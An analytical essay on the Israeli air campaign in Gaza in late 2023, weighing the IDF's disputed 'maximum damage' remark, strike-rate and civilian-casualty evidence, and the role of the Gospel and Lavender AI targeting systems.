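The IDF replied on 11 September that decisions on selecting and approving strikes are made "by human personnel only". Three days later, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that trained air force operations officers and military lawyers took part in the decisions. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes at length a seven-point rebuttal from 1 October, in which the military said that AI "has never independently selected targets". The military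 also denied ever approving a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians, and denied that its directives automatically approved a fixed number of deaths.

The military's best argument is that the interviewees saw only part of the targeting process. In i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official says that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees served only in the first. An analyst at that stage might record 40 people in a building and never learn that planners later waited until most of them had left. The IDF made the same point in its October rebuttal, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). The IDF added that the law requires armies to estimate civilian harm, so having an estimate does not show indifference.

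A reserve colonel described the later stages in *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (Eichner, 2026). He said that officers reject a target if they are uncertain about it, and that as the pilot he was the fourth stage and could delay the attack or change the bomb. His account is useful on how pilots work, but he had not seen the film and was responding to headlines and descriptions.

The IDF had not received a copy of the film either, and relied partly on a representative who attended a screening. On 11 September it said it could not verify whether the interviewees had served in the army, yet within two weeks an official was confident that all of them had worked in the first stage. He may have inferred this from their testimony, but that is weaker evidence than knowing who they were.

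The Guardian disputes the claim. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026), the newspaper says some interviewees took part in several stages, including final approval, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents. i24NEWS also notes that the IDF has not disclosed how often officers overrode the AI tools' recommendations. A high rate would be good evidence that the human checks were real, but a low rate could mean either that the tools were very reliable or that officers rarely questioned them.

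### Why the two replies are independent

The clarification and the replies about AI address different charges, and either could be true if the other were false. Even if Hagari spoke the disputed sentence word for word to reporters on 10 October, people could still have chosen every target, since officers can prefer damage to accuracy without using software. And if he was misquoted, analysts might still have approved the Gospel's suggestions after a quick glance.

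People can also choose the targets when the bombing is on a vast scale. *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary published by RUSI, largely accepts the Israeli account. It notes that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day, and concludes that human operators knew of and consented to every strike. If so, the IDF's officers, and not the Gospel, are responsible for the civilians those strikes killed.

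## Where the two accounts part, and what the evidence shows

The critics and the IDF both say that Israel widened its bombing in October 2023 and that its commanders wanted to do a great deal of damage. They disagree about whether Hagari said the disputed sentence, what he meant by *diyuk*, how much care officers took with the extra targets, and how far AI was responsible.

### Were those the words?

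No full Hebrew recording or transcript of the briefing to military correspondents appears to be public. The IDF says that Hagari's statements are "accessible to all", but its clarification doesn't link to this one. Some of his briefings were available. For example, an IDF summary from 16 October, which Airwars archived, links to a Hebrew video of that day's briefing. The UN commission of inquiry cited a Hebrew recording from 10 October, but the words it quoted resemble his public statement that evening rather than the disputed passage.

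In one English version Hagari dismisses accuracy, and in the other he is "balancing" it against damage. The two are closer than the IDF's flat denial suggests, because someone who weighs two things and then announces a focus on one has ranked them. Suppose he said in Hebrew something like "between accuracy and the scope of damage, we are now focusing on maximum damage". A reporter who needed a short quotation could easily have turned that into "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The IDF could then truthfully say that Hagari never spoke that sentence, even if the reporter honestly believed it kept his meaning.

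The reported remark is probably a compressed paraphrase that newspapers printed as a quotation. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than the alternatives. If a newspaper had made the sentence up, it would be odd for the IDF's own version to contain both "damage" and "accuracy". If Hagari had said exactly what was printed, the IDF would have taken a risk by denying it, because a group of Israeli reporters had heard him. The words "focusing on maximum damage" are safer to quote, because the IDF attributes them to him.

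### What did *diyuk* mean?

The IDF's reading, that Hagari meant accuracy in selecting targets and not in aiming at them, fits his English text from that morning.

But the clarification also lists munitions among the subjects of the briefing. A Community Note in Birdwatch Archive, citing a Guardian article of 10 October, pairs the remark with Hagari's statement that Israel had already dropped "hundreds of tons of bombs". In a passage about bombs, "accuracy" would most naturally mean where they land. The Guardian may have joined the two statements itself, as reporters often combine sentences from different parts of a briefing. Still, the pairing makes the "exactness" reading less certain than the IDF claims, though it remains plausible. Only the surrounding Hebrew could confirm it.

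If the IDF's clarification is right, the IDF conceded a shift towards hitting more targets when it described "striking as many Hamas military targets as possible". It did not admit that crews aimed carelessly, that analysts stopped checking their intelligence or that the air force targeted civilians. A critic who quotes the clarification as a confession of indiscriminate bombing overstates what the IDF conceded.

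The shift has a legal consequence, though, which the IDF doesn't discuss. As an army works down its list from the best targets, each strike brings less military advantage, so proportionality allows fewer civilian deaths. If destroying a rocket depot could justify a risk to five civilians, destroying the home of a junior member might justify a risk to none. An army that tries to hit everything therefore needs stricter limits for its lesser targets. +972 Magazine's sources described looser limits for both the most and the least important targets. One said that the number of civilian deaths permitted in an attack on a senior official had risen from dozens to hundreds.

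Tishler said the air force had attacked entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". That goes further than the IDF's explanation of Hagari's remark, which is about which items on a list the air force hit.

Tischler also said every attack had a legitimate military target, and both claims can be true if the targets were dense enough. The army said it had struck 182 power targets in the Shuja'iyya neighbourhood and 312 in Al-Furqan. An air force that hits 312 targets in one neighbourhood can flatten it even if every strike is accurate. This is also how Tischler could call the campaign "precise" in December, although someone who read only that statement would not have pictured neighbourhoods in that condition.

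Tishler also told military reporters that the air force no longer used roof knocking "where there is an enemy", because the practice was for short rounds of fighting and not for war. The IDF told +972 that it still gave warnings, including more than 25,000 live phone calls. But dropping one kind of warning is a change in precautions, so whatever Hagari meant by *diyuk*, the air force changed more than how it selected targets.

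### Did the bombing increase?

It did, by a wide margin. +972 gives the army's total for the first 35 days of this war and totals for four earlier ones, from which the daily averages follow:

| War | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

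The 2023 rate was about three times that of 2021, roughly four times that of 2014, and more than double that of 2012. The air force also kept it up for more than four times as long as in the 2012 war. The pace was highest in the first five days, when the air force struck 2,687 targets, or 537 a day. Over the next 30 days it averaged about 410 a day.

The army classed 1,329 of those first 2,687 targets, just under half, as power targets. It had struck nine power targets in the whole of the 2021 war. The IDF's spokesman said the strikes damaged "operational headquarters" and assets that armed groups used inside residential buildings. +972's sources said such links to Hamas were often a pretext in earlier wars. If that was still true in October 2023, "maximum damage" to Hamas's military apparatus poorly describes half the campaign when Hagari spoke.

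The totals can't show how accurate the strikes were, because a count of targets doesn't record where the bombs landed, whether the intelligence was right or who was inside. They can't show whether the strikes were lawful either, since destroying 429 isolated rocket launchers in a day could be lawful, while a single strike could be a war crime. Targets also vary in size, from a launcher to a 12-storey tower, and the Israeli air force dropped 6,000 bombs in the first five days, an average of more than two per target.

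The wars also had different aims, and the ground invasion that began in late October 2023 needed air support. *Legal Questions Answered and Unanswered in Israel’s Air War in Gaza* (Garlasco, 2024) lists the main criticisms of the campaign as the extreme level of civilian deaths, the choice of weapons and the way Israel used them, none of which can be judged from a strike rate.

### Individual strikes

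The UN human rights office's *Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks during the conflict in Gaza* (2024) examines six attacks between 9 October and 2 December 2023, including the bombing of the Jabalia market and of the Taj3 tower in Gaza City. The office verified 218 deaths in the attacks, and used images of the damage and remnants of weapons to work out what Israel had dropped. It concluded that Israel may have repeatedly violated the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

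The bombs it identified were guided and weighed 250 to 2,000 pounds. Its main criticism was of the use of such powerful weapons in crowded places, which more accurate bombing would not have addressed. The attack on the market took place on 9 October, the day before the briefing, so it can't have resulted from anything Hagari said there.

Israel's mission in Geneva called the report "factually, legally, and methodologically flawed" and said that the office had at best a partial picture. The objection has some force, because judging proportionality requires knowing what the commander expected to gain. But Israel holds most of the missing facts. Airwars found that the strike on the tower, which it calls Al-Taj, killed at least 101 people, 44 of them children. The IDF released footage that it said showed attacks on a "Hamas terror tunnel", but gave no further explanation. A more serious limit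 is that the UN office picked out six grave attacks, which show what some strikes did but can't be used to estimate a rate for 15,000.

Other strikes went wrong in different ways. On 10 October, the day of the briefing, the air force bombed an apartment building in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood and killed 40 people. According to +972, Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived there but was out at the time. In December the army hit the Maghazi camp with the wrong type of munition, a military official admitted in a Times of Israel report archived by Airwars. The official said the army could have avoided the "extensive collateral damage". The day before, Tischler had said that the air force made mistakes but that they were exceptional.

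For its 31 October strike on the Jabalia camp, by contrast, Israel named a target, the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, and said it had struck him and his base. Airwars counted at least 126 civilians killed, including 69 children. Even perfect intelligence and aim would not settle whether the strike was proportionate.

Attacks on tunnels come closest to what the reported remark means in ordinary English. AURDIP's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a French academic association's copy of a later investigation by +972 and Local Call, describes how the army attacked underground targets without knowing their precise location. It used bunker-buster bombs, which release carbon monoxide that can kill people in a tunnel hundreds of metres away. In these attacks, the army made up for poor accuracy with greater destructive power. Tischler defended heavy bombs on the grounds that they explode underground,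 which reduces blast and debris at the surface. This does little to protect people living directly above, and the investigation reports that such strikes brought down several apartment buildings on their occupants without warning.

### The share of civilians among the dead

Casualty counts cover far more strikes but are weaker evidence of why people died. In a December 2023 analysis in Haaretz, Yagil Levy, a sociologist at the Open University of Israel, put the civilian share of deaths from air strikes at about 40% in three campaigns between 2012 and 2022, 33% in a short campaign in May 2023, and 61% in the first three weeks of this war. An increase from 40% to 61% means that nearly five civilians died for every three fighters, up from two.

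Levy's figure is more useful than the strike totals, because a faster campaign with unchanged standards would kill more people without changing the share who were civilians. A rise this large suggests that something besides the pace changed. It could have been the limits on collateral damage, the types of target, the warnings or the quality of the intelligence, but the percentage doesn't show which.

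Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* covers the month of the briefing incident by incident, using local reports and the names of the dead. It counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in 25 days of October 2023, nearly four times as many as Airwars had recorded in any month of any other conflict. The IDF generally responds to such figures by saying that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians and uses those civilians as shields. This can explain a high toll, but it explains the rise since earlier wars less well, because Israel said the same of Hamas in those wars.

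Israel has also long objected that the death toll comes from a Hamas-run health ministry and doesn't separate fighters from civilians. The objection to the source has weakened. +972 noted in 2023 that the ministry's figures did not differ much from Israeli estimates, and in early 2026 international media reported that the IDF had accepted them. Israel Hayom (2026), which treated the episode as a public relations failure, reported that fewer than 150 people had viewed an official's notice distancing the army from the story, and that the IDF had posted no denial on its English-language channels. The objection about fighters still stands, because agreeing on the total doesn't establish which of the dead were fighters.

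In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call approached that problem using Israeli data. They reported that a classified military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025, when the ministry's toll stood at 53,000. That would mean about 83% of the dead were civilians. The IDF said the figures were incorrect. The percentage is likely too high, because the list left out fighters whom the army had killed but could not name. But Israeli officials had publicly claimed about 20,000 dead fighters, and even that number gives a civilian share of 62%, close to Levy's.

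Michael Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza instead of relying on the ministry's records. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by early January 2025, well above the official toll, and found that women, children and people over 64 made up 56% of them. Age and sex don't prove who was a fighter, and neither this survey nor the database separates air strikes from ground fighting. Both are good evidence that the killing was vast and that most of the dead were probably civilians, but they can't show how many died because an analyst or a machine made a mistake.

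### Errors in AI targeting

The only published error rate for an Israeli AI targeting system is for Lavender, which marked people, not the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Its sources said intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists, about two weeks into the war.

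If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This is not a death count, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The true error rate may have been different, since someone could be "linked to Hamas" without being a fighter.

A human check might have caught many of those mistakes, but one officer told Abraham (2024) that he spent about "20 seconds" on each target. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A check that confirmed only that the target was a man would catch the mistake if a woman was carrying a militant's phone, but not if the militant's brother was carrying it.

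The IDF replied by citing its rules on independent checks, while the officers described what happened in practice, so both accounts could be correct. The IDF has not published its own error rate or any record of how long the checks took, so the best evidence available is the testimony of six unnamed officers. Their testimony supports the charge of carelessness far better than Hagari's reported remark does, but it can't show what he meant, because the army approved the lists after he spoke.

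### Was AI the cause?

At Kochavi's figure of 100 new targets a day, 35 days would yield roughly 3,500 targets, or 23% of the 15,000 that the air force struck. Even if all 3,500 were struck, more than three-quarters of the targets hit would have come from somewhere else.

The sum may be far too low, because Kochavi was describing 2021 and output seems to have grown. In 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank told The Jerusalem Post that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. Later that year the army reportedly identified 12,000 targets in 27 days, enough to supply nearly the whole campaign. But those totals include the work of hundreds of analysts, and nobody outside the army knows how many of the targets began with the Gospel.

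The calculation is even less certain because, according to +972's sources, the army already had files on the vast majority of potential targets in Gaza. The very high pace of the first five days would make sense if the air force was working through those files. On 13 October the air force claimed, in a post that Airwars archived, to have destroyed about 750 targets in a single night. That is more than the Gospel would produce in a week at Kochavi's rate. But some of the stored files may have come from the Gospel before the war. No public count shows how many strikes started with one of its recommendations, so the true share could be well below or well above 23%.

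In 2012, seven years before the army set up its AI-based targeting division, the air force struck 188 targets a day, more than it managed with the division's help in 2021. It could evidently bomb at a high rate for a week without AI, but it struggled to keep going, running out of worthwhile targets in both 2014 and 2021. In 2023, it had not run out after nearly two months. AI is probably part of the explanation, along with looser limits on civilian deaths, which made more of the old target files usable, and the ground invasion, which gave the air force new targets as troops met resistance.

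How much to blame AI for the destruction depends on what the army would have done without it. AI was a cause if the army would otherwise have struck far fewer places. It was a means if commanders had already decided on heavy bombing and AI helped them carry it out. It was incidental to any strike that would have gone ahead anyway.

AI seems incidental to the targeting of the towers, since finding a pretext to strike one hardly requires machine learning. A former intelligence official told +972 that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could do so.

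The homes of junior militants are a different case because there are thousands of them, and finding them by hand would have taken analysts a very long time. But before each strike, an officer still had to decide that a junior member was worth bombing and that his family's deaths were acceptable. Officers would have turned down many of these recommendations under the older rules, and without AI they would have had far fewer homes to approve under the new ones. AI was therefore a means of carrying out these strikes, and probably also one reason there were so many.

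AI did not cause the decision to seek maximum damage. Hagari was already describing that aim on the fourth day of the war, and commanders could have chosen it without AI.
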